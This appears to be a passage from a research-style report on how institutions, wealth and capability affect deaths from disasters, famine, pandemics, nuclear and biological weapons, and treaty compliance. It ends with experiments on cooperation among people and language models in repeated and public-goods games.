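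Recent armed conflict was the best predictor of deaths. This complicates the comparison between institutions and wealth, because war destroys both, along with infrastructure such as dams. Years of civil war had left the dams above the Libyan city of Derna in poor repair when they burst in a storm in September 2023. The flood may have killed more than 10,000 people.

Two cyclones allow a fairer comparison because they hit very poor countries with similar incomes. Cyclone Sidr hit Bangladesh in November 2007 and killed about 3,400 people. Six months later, Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar and left about 138,000 dead or missing, although India's weather service had warned Myanmar two days in advance. Bangladesh had shelters and tens of thousands of volunteers trained to spread warnings and help people evacuate. Myanmar had little of this, and its government obstructed foreign aid afterwards. Relief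 operations also excluded poor and ethnically discriminated communities, according to *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025).

Nargis, however, struck a low-lying delta whose people had little experience of strong cyclones. Bangladesh had reason to prepare because it had lost at least 300,000 people in 1970 and about 138,000 in 1991. Satellites and forecasts also made Bangladesh's evacuations possible, though Myanmar had a forecast too.

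### Can a democracy have a famine?

The economist Amartya Sen went further, claiming that no substantial famine has ever happened in a democracy with a relatively free press. Sen argued that people usually starve because they can no longer afford food, even when there is enough of it. A government can prevent this fairly cheaply by handing out food or paying people to work on public projects, and one that faces elections and newspapers has a strong reason to do so. India's last great famine killed about 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. China's famine of 1958–62 killed tens of millions, when nobody could publicly criticise the policies that caused it.

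The most disputed case is the Indian state of Bihar, where the harvest failed in 1966. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) describes how the central government at first denied that the crisis was severe. The state government would not declare a famine before an election, and a new government later declared one. Official records, which are unreliable, suggest 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, or about 50,000 and 175,000 deaths in a population of about 50 million. Most of the grain that reached Bihar came from the United States.

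Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, uses Bihar to challenge Sen's argument and objects that it relies partly on assumptions about human motivation. Plümper and Neumayer explain that those assumptions leave out the cost of famine relief to everyone else, through taxes or higher food prices. If few voters are hungry, a government may therefore gain support by doing nothing. It has more reason to act when many people are affected and foreigners pay for the food. In data from 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000, democracies had fewer famine deaths, and those two conditions reduced deaths more in democracies than in autocracies. However, famine deaths are rare and hard to count, so a few poor estimates could affect the results.

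A count of African famines also supports a weaker version of Sen's claim. The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* lists 22 since independence. Thirteen were in autocracies without meaningful elections, eight in countries with unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria, during the Boko Haram insurgency), and none in liberal democracies.

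The strength of this evidence depends on how common democracy was. If a fifth of the years in the data were democratic and famine were equally likely everywhere, we would expect four or five of the 22 famines to occur in democracies, and the chance of at most one would be about 5 per cent. The evidence on liberal democracies alone is much weaker. If they accounted for a twentieth of the years, there would be a 32 per cent chance that none of the famines occurred in them, even if they gave no protection. Seventeen of the 22 famines took place during conflicts, so peace may explain part of the pattern.

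Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested Sen's reasoning more directly by comparing Indian states, which share a constitution. *Role of income and government responsiveness in reducing the death toll* cites their finding that state governments responded more to floods where more people read newspapers. They found the same for poor harvests. When food production fell by 10 per cent, states with typical newspaper circulation increased public food distribution by about 1 per cent, while those in the top quarter increased it by at least 2.3 per cent. Newspaper readers are also better educated and often richer, which could explain part of the difference, although Besley and Burgess adjusted for income.

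A free press cannot help much if the government has no means to act. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), almost all famines in countries with above-average freedom of expression struck where the state had collapsed or could not act, or where a minority was being targeted. Malawi, which had a small famine in 2002, had almost no choice in its economic policy. Our World in Data attributes the worldwide fall in famine deaths to technology, economic development and stable democracies together.

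Democracy also does less to prevent ordinary hunger, which gets less news coverage than famine. Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out in 1989 that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those from China's whole famine. China had provided better basic health care and food distribution without elections or a free press.

### Trust and vaccines

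In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how prepared they are for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) examined whether such scores predicted how 177 countries fared from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as age and national income.

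Neither preparedness scores nor health-care capacity was associated with lower infection rates or a lower risk of death among people who caught the virus. Age explained 47 per cent of the differences between countries in that risk, and income explained 3 per cent. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 13 per cent of infections (plausible range 6 to 18 per cent), and doing the same for trust in other people might have prevented 40 per cent (24 to 51 per cent). Cooperative habits may therefore have helped most, with formal institutions contributing less.

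The link may not be causal. Trusting countries also tend to be more equal and less corrupt, and a survey cannot show which of these made people keep their distance or stay at home when ill. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids some of the differences between countries by studying only one. It used surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic could not have affected the answers, and found lower mortality where people were more trusting. Income inequality might still explain part of this.

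In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues challenged the result on preparedness. Poor countries tend to score badly on the index, but they also have young populations and fail to record many deaths, which can make preparation look useless. Ledesma's team instead estimated excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and adjusted them for age. By this measure, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, though the United States still did much worse than its score would predict. The 2022 study had also tried to correct for age and poor records, so the two studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Preparation might reduce deaths from all causes, for example by keeping hospitals working, without preventing many infections.

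Vaccines are the best evidence for capability. British regulators authorised the first fully tested one in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, 63 per cent of those that would otherwise have occurred. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated that it had prevented only about 2.5 million by October 2024. They assumed, among other things, that the virus was less deadly. Both figures come from models of a world without vaccines, in which people might also have behaved differently.

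Many people with access to a Covid vaccine did not take it. Hong Kong and New Zealand are both rich, and both kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021. Hong Kong had plenty of vaccine, but when a large outbreak began in early 2022, about two thirds of its people over 80 were unvaccinated, compared with only a few per cent in New Zealand. By the end of May, about 9,000 of Hong Kong's 7.4 million people had died of Covid, roughly six times New Zealand's rate. Crowded care homes contributed to Hong Kong's higher death rate, but in these two places the vaccine supply also saved more lives where institutions got old people vaccinated.

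Poor countries often could not get enough Covid-19 vaccine. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each had met an international target of 20 per cent coverage by the end of 2021. The vaccines existed, and governments had agreed on a scheme to share them, but rich countries bought most of the early doses.

### Ancient droughts and fallen empires

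In a 2018 study, the anthropologist Peter Peregrine looked for similar patterns in the archaeological record of 33 ancient societies that lived through 22 climate-related disasters. He scored how many people could take part in each society's politics, and how much population, nutrition, conflict, village life and other conditions changed after the disaster. Societies with wider participation changed less. Strict social norms, which other researchers had expected to help people act together, made no clear difference.

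This is useful evidence because none of these societies had modern wealth or technology. But archaeologists have to infer both politics and resilience from bones, buildings and pottery, and a society may look exclusive because it had palaces and fragile because they disappeared. Some of the societies went through the same disaster, so they are not 33 independent tests. Large changes in a society may also mean that it is adapting well.

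Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, takes this argument much further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Kemp's "Goliaths" are states and empires in which a few people dominate the rest. They formed where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. As elites take more and compete for power, these societies become less able to survive shocks such as drought or invasion, and eventually one brings them down. On this view, strong institutions can be dangerous if only a few people control them. Kemp recommends deeper democracy and limits on wealth.

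Kemp, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found in a 2023 study of 324 premodern states that the risk of a state ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. If only random external shocks ended states, the risk would not depend on their age. However, the lifespans cannot show whether inequality weakened the states, because debt, soil erosion or the gradual growth of rivals could produce the same pattern.

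Kemp also argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people, who escaped taxes and, after the fall of Rome, grew taller. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins described a much grimmer aftermath in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). People in Britain lost the potter's wheel and tiled roofs, and cattle shrank across much of the former empire. Taller skeletons do not show that collapse was good overall, because the survivors of war and plague have more land each and eat better, which does not compensate those who died. Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be gentle, since few people can now grow their own food and some states have nuclear weapons.

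### Do institutions make countries rich?

If good institutions make countries rich, they deserve some of the credit for the lives that wealth saves. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2001 that institutions do have this effect. European colonists settled in places where they could survive, and set up protections for their own property there. In places where malaria and yellow fever killed many settlers, colonial powers built institutions for extracting wealth, and these often outlasted colonial rule. Since today's income cannot have caused settler mortality in the colonial era, differences in that mortality might show how institutions affect income today.

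Among 64 former colonies, those where settler mortality was 2.7 times as high scored on average 0.61 points lower on a 10-point scale of protection against expropriation. Their incomes were also about 43 per cent lower, or 0.57 lower on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the income difference by the score difference gives an estimated gain of 0.57/0.61 ≈ 0.94 in log income for each extra point of protection. By that estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's would eventually make it about seven times as rich.

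The division gives a sensible answer only if the mortality data predict institutions well enough. David Albouy argued in 2012 that they do not. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had assigned 36 of the 64 countries death rates from other countries, often on weak grounds. They had also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with those for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease much more often. When Albouy corrected for this, the denominator came too close to zero for the estimate to be reliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that Albouy had discarded far too much data, and that their result held if they capped the most extreme death rates.

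Even with perfect data, the method works only if settler mortality affects today's income solely through institutions. Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer objected in 2004 that settlers also brought their education and built schools. The estimated effect of institutions would then include the effect of human capital, meaning people's knowledge and skills. They found that a country's level of schooling in 1960 predicted its later growth, while constraints on its rulers did not. In their view, many poor countries first grow under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions later.

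Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego replied in 2014, using the historical locations of Protestant missionaries to estimate the effect of schooling separately. They still found a large effect of institutions, and the effect of schooling shrank to about what one would expect from the higher wages of educated workers. Their estimates still rely on settler mortality, so Albouy's criticism applies to them too.

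Both sides use Korea as evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union divided it in 1945, so North and South began with the same language and much the same culture. The South became rich, while a famine in the North in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Plümper and Neumayer describe how foreign food aid often went to officials and the army, while whole regions got none. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that the contrast between the two Koreas shows what property rights and markets can do. Glaeser and co-authors point out that both Koreas were dictatorships when the South's economy took off, so limits on its rulers cannot explain the growth. The disagreement depends largely on whether a dictator's respect for property counts as an institution. Under this report's definition, it does if people can rely on it to last, even without a parliament to enforce it.

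### From floods to unprecedented disasters

This dispute affects how to read every study that compares countries with equal incomes. Suppose better institutions prevent 10 deaths in every 100 directly, for example through evacuations, and another 30 by making the country richer over several decades. A study that holds income constant will count only the 10 as the effect of institutions. A study that ignores income may count more than 40, because countries also get rich for other reasons, such as oil. Disasters can also change institutions. Tol's review includes a study in which disasters increased corruption, possibly because relief money is easy to steal.

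Randomly choosing which communities get help would avoid these problems, but the estimates can still be imprecise. Tennant's *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality* used an existing randomised trial in the Philippines, and its estimates were still highly imprecise because a few extreme cases had too much influence. In Ferreira's data, 2,194 floods killed an average of 119 people each, or about 261,000 in total, and a single flood caused 138,000 of those deaths, more than half. Most of what researchers know about a typical disaster therefore comes from events that contributed little to the total death toll.

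Vesco and colleagues' findings suggest that institutions matter more as disasters get worse. Politics made only a modest difference to the predicted death toll of a typical flood, but it made a substantial difference to the chance that a flood would kill very many people. Even the worst floods in their data, however, left almost all of the world unharmed. Peregrine has suggested that the cooling that began in 536, when volcanic dust dimmed the sun, might show how societies would cope with a nuclear winter. But summers then were perhaps 2°C colder than usual, while some models of a large nuclear war predict a global drop of 7 or 8°C.

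Bangladesh could learn from its cyclones only because it survived them. The habits behind a good evacuation might also help in a new kind of emergency, if the response again depends on people believing a warning and following instructions. They would not help against a germ that spread before anyone noticed it.

Survivable disasters also leave somebody able to help. Bihar received American grain, and a rich country with a failed harvest can buy food abroad. Wealth protects a country less when every country needs the same thing at once. In the spring of 2021, India, the main supplier to the international vaccine-sharing scheme, restricted exports because its own people were dying, and poorer countries that relied on those doses waited months for them.

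## What has kept nuclear and biological weapons in check?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nine countries now have them. In *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, Evans (2026) counts more than 12,200 warheads, including about 2,000 American and Russian ones on high alert. Treaties, fear of retaliation, widespread revulsion against the weapons and luck may all have helped prevent their use.

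### Deterrence and the taboo

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that fear has done the most to keep nuclear weapons in check. He separates defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, from deterrence, which threatens enough harm in return that an attack isn't worth starting. A country with no defences can still deter an attack if it can punish the attacker afterwards. A severe enough punishment can deter even if it is unlikely. If an attacker hopes to gain 10 and would lose 1,000 if its target retaliated, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough to deter it.

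Nuclear weapons have to survive a first strike, or each side will be tempted to shoot first. Waltz cites a study in which the best Soviet surprise attack of the mid-1980s would still have left the United States with about 6,400 warheads. About 1,000 submarine warheads could have destroyed three quarters of Soviet industrial targets. Neither side could gain by attacking, so the peace was self-enforcing, whatever the rulers' character. The ability to retaliate also eased the commitment problem, because a declining state that can still strike back has less to fear from a rising one.

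Waltz contrasted the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev over Cuba in 1962 with the carelessness of Britain and France, which entered the Crimean War expecting an easy victory. He thought new nuclear states would become cautious too, and concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful.

But fear of retaliation cannot explain why states have not used nuclear weapons against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) gives the examples of the United States in Vietnam, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. She attributes their restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons first is wrong. The taboo is an informal institution, and a leader who broke it could expect to lose allies and standing.

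The best evidence for the taboo against using nuclear weapons comes from leaders who resented it. In early 1953 President Eisenhower wanted to end the Korean War and saw atomic weapons as a cheap way to do it. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity was no longer a constraint. In private meetings with their advisers, where they had no reason to pretend, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried more about what they called the "tabu" than about Soviet retaliation. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being.

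Despite the taboo, the National Security Council approved a plan in May 1953 to use atomic weapons against China if the peace talks failed. A few weeks later, China agreed to acceptable terms. Tannenwald thinks the taboo allowed time for this agreement, but does not claim that it explains most of the record. Under Truman, the military chiefs also had practical reasons for not using the bomb in Korea, such as a lack of good targets and a wish to save bombs for Europe. Those reasons were partly linked to the taboo, because Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed preparations for using it on a battlefield.

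The public may only weakly enforce the taboo against using nuclear weapons, although Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, credits a grassroots antinuclear movement with helping to create it. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. According to Stanford News (2017), 60 per cent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Presidents may be more reluctant than survey respondents because they would have to face angry allies afterwards. Officials can also weaken the taboo. In nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026), the analyst Joe Cirincione argues that a secret American review may bring back battlefield nuclear weapons for early use in a conventional war, though his evidence is mostly officials' comments.

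### Six minutes in November 1979

Neither fear nor revulsion prevents accidents. On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber and missile force. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. About ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar stations and checked the satellite data, which showed no missiles, and they called off the alarm after about six minutes.

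Evans estimates that an American or Russian president would have only four to eight minutes to decide whether to launch. Some of the checking would happen before those minutes began, but there would be little time to correct a mistake.

The air force moved such tests to a separate site, but in June 1980 the screens showed incoming missiles again. The warning computers constantly checked their lines by sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the alarm was false.

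In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), another political scientist, Scott Sagan, used incidents like these to test two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that an organisation can run a hazardous system almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, train people well, add backups and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory predicts that serious accidents will happen anyway if a system's parts interact in unforeseen ways and too quickly for anyone to step in. Sagan found many close calls in the records of the American nuclear forces and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He reached this conclusion even though the forces had seemed to support high reliability theory, since they had money and strict discipline and had never set off a nuclear explosion by accident.

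Some backup systems created dangers of their own. In the 1960s a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs patrolled near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have cut off contact with the radar just as sensors reported a blast beside it, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military units often hid or played down their mistakes to protect their reputations, so the military learned less from them.

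Defenders of the system can answer that the officers in 1979 checked the sensors, as their procedures required, and that none of these accidents led to war. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* argues that fear of destruction therefore cannot be a permanent basis for order, and that nuclear powers need to build trust.

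### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Waltz counted seven in 1981, although by one estimate more than forty countries could have built a bomb. Since then Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, while South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, may explain part of the gap. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors know what to look for because making the material for a bomb takes large industrial plants, but they could do little about the easily made bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment.

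Waltz thought most countries had their own reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Many felt safe enough among their neighbours, and others, such as South Korea, would have lost American support by building a bomb. South Korea did start a secret programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure, which is evidence that power matters more than rules. But Sweden and Switzerland also abandoned their plans, and Tannenwald notes that neither had an American guarantee. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that NPT members were less likely to seek the bomb, even after adjusting for the fact that countries with little interest in one were more likely to join. The adjustment cannot be perfect, because nobody can observe what a government would have wanted without the treaty.

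Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the NPT. Inspectors visited only the sites that Iraq declared, and they discovered the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up a stronger inspection agreement, but countries can choose whether to accept it. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the latest of the treaty's regular review conferences was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. The treaty remains in force, but other governments may conclude from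 those attacks that a bomb would protect them better than inspections do.

### After New START

The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals greatly since the Cold War, and Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of treaties. The end of the Cold War deserves some of the credit too, because it made both sides more willing to sign. The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed launchers. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, these forces are now without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

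New START's limits appear to have largely held in the treaty's final years, even without inspections. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. American officials still saw no large-scale breach, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Both countries had planned their forces around the limits, could still watch each other by satellite, and knew that the other could respond to a breach. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, and loading American submarines would take many months.

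Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting the limits after the treaty expired, but Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November 2026 both met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the three leaders repeated that nuclear war "must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

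### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it created no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack.

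The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, using a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible.

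Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed how large the programme was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. A team led by Meselson then went to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

The Soviet Union had little reason to fear detection or punishment. The convention restrained governments that had little use for germ weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them. It still had some effect there, because the Soviets had to hide their programme, and once Pasechnik had exposed it, other governments could demand that they comply.

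Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than missiles, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a tiny sample can become a large stock within weeks. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss violators and expose commercial secrets. For most of its existence, the convention's support office has had three or four staff, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500. But even inspectors can't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

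Countries may have avoided using biological weapons in recent wars mainly because they are hard to use. They act slowly and can spread back to the attacker's own people. Small groups have struggled with them too. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. People were safe in that case because the attackers lacked capability, and advances in biology could remove that protection.

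### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of these chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

Refrigerators and spray cans everywhere contained CFCs, but a few companies made most of the supply, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments therefore had few factories to control. DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the research as limits became more likely, so the prospect of regulation helped produce the substitutes that made compliance cheap.

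The United States also had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett uses an official estimate that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths.

Many poorer countries had less to gain, and they wanted cheap refrigerators. The protocol gave them other reasons to join. It barred members from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Suppose joining costs a country 4, and losing this trade with the whole world would cost it 10. If members make up a share *n* of the world market, staying out costs 10*n*, so joining is cheaper once *n* is above 40 per cent. The protocol was to take effect only when countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified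 it. Staying out would then cost about 6.7 in this example. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to cover their additional costs.

Cheating is relatively easy to detect because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen.

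### When did treaties hold?

| Agreement | Could others detect a breach? | What members gave up | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Yes, by inspection and satellite | Warheads above a level that both had planned around | Broadly held until it expired |
| NPT | Often, but not always at undeclared sites | A weapon that many did not think they needed | Few new nuclear states, some cheating |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | A weapon that most thought of little use | A founding member cheated for years |
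| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from air samples | Chemicals that had substitutes | Almost complete phase-out |

The agreements held best when others could detect a breach and respond to it, and when members had to give up little to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that compliance may be high only because governments sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. This may be true of New START and of the American decision to give up germ weapons. It is less true of the Montreal Protocol, because China and India had planned to use many more CFCs, and members tightened the limits several times.

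Capability helped the rules work in the successful cases. Satellites and air samples made cheating visible, and new chemicals made compliance cheap. Power also mattered, since the United States could threaten to abandon South Korea, and countries with large markets could shut out those that refused to join the Montreal Protocol.

### Learning from a catastrophe that has not happened

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so rival nuclear powers have gone 77 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of a record this long would be 0.9⁷⁷, or about 0.03 per cent. But the record is weak evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year it is 93 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should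 now give the higher one a probability of about 33 per cent.

The record may deserve even less weight if a war would have killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people will underestimate such dangers because they can look back only on histories that somebody survived. Suppose a war had a 50 per cent chance of happening and, if it happened, a 10 per cent chance of leaving survivors. Then 50 per cent of possible histories contain no war, and 5 per cent contain a war with survivors. Only about 9 per cent (5/55) of the histories that anyone can look back on contain a war, although the true risk was 50 per cent.

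The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that survival can still be evidence. A prisoner who finds that fifty marksmen have all missed has reason to think they meant to, because survival is much more likely if they did. This holds even though the prisoner could not have been alive to observe any other outcome. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to a whole civilisation. The difficulty of drawing conclusions from survival is probably smaller for nuclear war than for dangers that would leave nobody alive. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave nearly 3 billion.

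Close calls provide more data than the absence of nuclear war, but they are hard to interpret. The best-known false alarms came in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. If each had a one in fifty chance of starting a war, the risk from these four alarms was about 0.1 per cent a year. If the chance was one in five, the risk was about 1 per cent. Counting alarms doesn't settle which estimate is right, because that depends on how likely the remaining checks were to fail.

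Smaller accidents leave witnesses, so researchers can study them without this survivorship problem, but only if someone reports them. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for 13 years, and Sagan had to find many American accidents in documents that had been secret for decades.

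## Do more capable agents cooperate better, or does that depend on the rules?

In a laboratory, researchers can change either the players or the rules while keeping the other fixed, which they can't do with historical events such as the Cold War. They have now run both kinds of experiment with people and with AI agents. The players usually compete for a little money or for imaginary points, so the results are weak evidence about how anyone who might control an arsenal would behave, but better evidence about whether more capable agents tend to cooperate more.

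### Clever people in repeated games

The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). Participants took a test that involved completing abstract visual patterns. The researchers then put high scorers into some sessions and low scorers into others, where they played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. If both players cooperated, they got 48 each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner.

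Cooperation can last in a repeated game with these payoffs if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 8 per cent, so both groups had good reason to cooperate. At first they cooperated about equally often. As the sessions went on, the high scorers came close to full cooperation, while the low scorers cooperated less and less. Low scorers were slightly more likely to defect on a partner who had just cooperated, and these repeated defections gradually reduced cooperation in their group.

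When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, the difference between the groups disappeared. Intelligence mattered most in games where players had to give up something now to gain more later. It seems to have helped people work out that cooperation was in their interest and keep cooperating, rather than making them kinder. Groups of agreeable or conscientious people cooperated more at first, but their advantage faded.

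In a later experiment, the same researchers found that overall cooperation was higher when they mixed high and low scorers than when they kept the two apart. Low scorers earned more in the mixed sessions, and high scorers earned less.

Changing the rules can change how much the same people cooperate. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let players choose each round between two groups. Members of both could pay into a common pot that benefited their whole group, but only members of one could also pay to fine each other. At first about a third of players chose the group with fines. By the end almost all had moved there and were contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

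However, fines do not work everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities, in which a player could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Under this rule, people in Boston contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20, compared with 5.7 in Athens. In Athens and several other cities, many players fined the generous contributors, possibly in revenge for earlier fines. Such fines were more common in countries with a weak rule of law. The same rule had different effects depending on the habits people brought to the game.

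### Models that keep their points

In early results with AI, greater ability seemed to make cooperation worse. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In one game, each model had 100 points and chose whether to keep them or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, a player who gives 100 points gets only 50 back, although the group gains 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary model, gave its points away 96 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the company's reasoning model o1.

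David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported something similar in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which models played a version of the game with a choice between two groups. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, give the contribution rates as 69 to 94 per cent for ordinary models and 27 to 63 per cent for reasoning models. In a single round, a model earns most by keeping its points. When the game repeats and players can fine each other, that choice is harder to call clever, because people in that position learned to do better by contributing.

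The recent models in CoopEval defected with or without reasoning, so reasoning is probably not the whole explanation for defection. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models, including those that do not reason aloud, on examples of reasoning.

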